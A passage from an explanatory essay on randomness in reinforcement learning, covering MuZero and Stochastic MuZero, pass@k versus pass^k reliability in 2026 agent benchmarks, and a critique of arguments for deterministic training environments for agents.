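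*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls the exponential a peculiar choice that became popular because it is mathematically convenient. It instead uses the probability that the optimal policy would visit each state and take each action there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the original framework but warns that exact inference produces risk-seeking policies in stochastic environments.

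### Planning with a learned model

FF-Replan removes the randomness from a model it already has. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go and Atari games, has to learn its model, which is deterministic. MuZero plans by searching through sequences of actions and predicting a single future for each.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains how this can go wrong. Suppose an agent can take the road for a reward of 7 or walk to a viewpoint, where it sees whether there is ice on the ledge. If the ledge is clear, it can cross for a reward of 10, and otherwise it goes home with nothing. There is ice on half of all days, so the viewpoint is worth 5. In the past, the agent has crossed only on clear days, so crossing after visiting the viewpoint has always earned a reward of 10. A model that predicts rewards from the actions alone correctly values the viewpoint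 at 5 when the search looks one step ahead, but values it at 10 when the search looks two steps ahead.

MuZero nevertheless did surprisingly well in that paper's random environments. One reason is that its search concentrates on actions the agent usually takes, so it may not explore the misleading branch. Representing chance explicitly also adds branches to the tree, so the search can't go as deep with the same amount of computation.

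In 2022, Ioannis Antonoglou and colleagues introduced Stochastic MuZero in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*. The program divides each step into the direct effect of the action, which is deterministic, and a random event that follows. In backgammon, for example, the direct effect is the board position after a player's move, and the random event is the next dice roll. The search alternates between decisions and chance events, and the program learns for itself what the chance events are. Julian Schrittwieser, one of its developers, reports in a blog post (2022) that it found 21 possible events in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and only one in Go.

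Stochastic MuZero played Go as well as MuZero, so the more general model did not reduce its performance in a deterministic game. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports that Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points in the full game of 2048, where a new tile appears at random after each move. HyperAI lists rounder figures of 500,000 for Stochastic MuZero and 300,000 for MuZero. In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the strong program GNU Backgammon at its "Grandmaster" setting while searching far fewer positions. That result does not show how much the stochastic model helped, because the opponent was not MuZero.

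The independent comparison in *LightZero* (2023) found a smaller advantage, with Stochastic MuZero only marginally better than MuZero at 2048. Stochastic MuZero also began to struggle when new tiles could have five different values instead of two, which raises the number of possible results of a move from 32 to 80. *λ-models* (2023) adds to the case against deterministic models, with experiments suggesting that MuZero's way of learning values is itself flawed in random environments. Planners with explicit chance events remain in use. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), for example, uses one from the same family.

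### Running the same agent again

Many current tests of general-purpose agents give a language model a task on a computer, such as fixing software or processing an order. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent may complete a task once and fail it the next time. Researchers distinguish pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

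*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 runs averaged 17.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average chance of succeeding in all 20, at 47.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second at 46.9%, although it ranked fifth in single-run success, at 58.3%.

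(These estimates are a little generous. They raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes still counts for 0.36. GPT-5.2's estimate is 11.8%, but it succeeded every time on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.)

If GPT-6 Astra had a 58.3% chance of success on each task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about once in 50,000 tries. The actual figure is far higher because the model almost always succeeds on some tasks and often fails on others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that scores hardly changed between runs on most tasks but varied widely on a minority. Agents passed 24 tasks at least once, but passed only 12 of those every time.

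Other recent results are similar. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores were two to three times lower when agents had to succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) ran 17 tasks five times each and found that a system can become more likely to succeed within three attempts without becoming more consistent. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, leaves out pass@k because repeated retries do not match the expected use of the agents.

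Consistency also differs from competence. In one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right, and the best agent did so on only 11% of the tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency separately from robustness, predictability and safety. According to a summary of that work, reliability improved only modestly over 18 months while accuracy improved substantially. In Princeton's reliability tracker, agents tend to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

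### Whether the agent or the environment is random

A low pass^k can come from randomness in the environment or from variation in the agent's behavior. Even a perfect agent that has to cross the ledge at q = 0.2 has only an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. In a deterministic environment, any variation must come from the agent.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, is close to this second case because it restores the same starting state before every run. One model's score on a single task still ranged from 0 to 0.679. On another task, a model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in a later one. The paper concludes that randomness in the environment cannot explain these differences.

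*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that success rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and that some variation remained even when the language model was set to always choose its most likely word. Tools and timing, which are part of the environment, may contribute. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists response delays, usage limits and unstable online services as further sources, but notes that evaluations usually do not measure how much of the variation comes from the agent and how much from the environment.

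One can separate the agent's randomness from the environment's by rerunning the agent with the environment's seed fixed, then repeating this with other seeds. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between the ledge and the road at q = 0.2. The total variance of its reward is 8.25. The agent's coin accounts for 4.25, which is the average variance when the seed is fixed. The ledge accounts for the other 4, which is the variance in mean reward between seeds.

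Current tests therefore include some random transitions, but mostly by accident, as when a website changes between runs. Sticky actions, by contrast, add a known amount of randomness to every game. A test that resets perfectly could also reward an agent for memorising actions, but only if it had practised on the same tasks.

### The case for deterministic training environments

Some researchers want less randomness in agents' environments. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that people using websites and business software can tolerate shuffled search results and variable delays, but that agents carrying out long tasks cannot. Both work at Alibaba Group, whose online marketplaces resemble the commercial environments the paper recommends for training and using agents.

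If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability δ, a task with k steps succeeds with probability δᵏ. Ding and Wang give the example of buying supplies in six steps, from finding a supplier to checking the delivery. The whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time at δ = 0.9 and 26% of the time at δ = 0.8.

Ding and Wang's definition of "deterministic" has four parts. Repeated queries must give consistent results, the results must be in order of relevance, an independent source must be able to check them, and they must arrive within a stated time. This is stricter than the usual meaning of determinism in some ways and looser in others. A shop that always gives the same wrong stock level is deterministic in the usual sense but fails this definition. The quantity δ departs even further from the usual meaning, because it measures only whether responses are correct. Ding and Wang say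 that the shop would have δ = 0, while a random environment could have a high δ.

Their best argument is that AI developers are running short of outside confirmation that a model's output is true, rather than short of text. A payment that clears or a shipment that arrives provides this confirmation, so they expect training on such outcomes to work better than training on simulations or on a model's own output. They propose experiments that could prove them wrong. They also consider it more practical to adapt environments to agents than to build agents that can cope with any environment. On this view, a tidied-up marketplace with checkable results is better for training than a realistic one where nobody can tell whether the agent succeeded.

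Checkable outcomes are valuable for training because an agent can't learn from a wrong reward. They also reduce the damage from unreliable steps. If the agent can detect each failure and retry once, the six-step purchase at δ = 0.9 succeeds 94% of the time instead of 53%, though Ding and Wang reply that retries use up a limited budget. Checkable outcomes need not be predictable, however. In backgammon, anyone can verify the dice, the moves and the winner, and Stochastic MuZero learned to play it very well.

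Ding and Wang also attribute much of agents' poor performance on long tasks to unstable environments. The SaaS-Bench results suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because scores varied widely even with identical starting states. A deterministic environment would not remove the agent's own randomness.

Machado and colleagues reproduce a 2015 Atari experiment in which Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone compared agents that had memorised deterministic games with agents trained under small random disturbances. The memorising agents did better without randomness, but much worse under several mild kinds of it. This result matters for a general-purpose agent as Zhu defines it, because Zhu's objective averages reward over random transitions as well as over environments and tasks. Ding and Wang limit their claim to tasks with verifiable outcomes, and an agent that works only in marketplaces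 meeting their definition might rarely encounter such disturbances.
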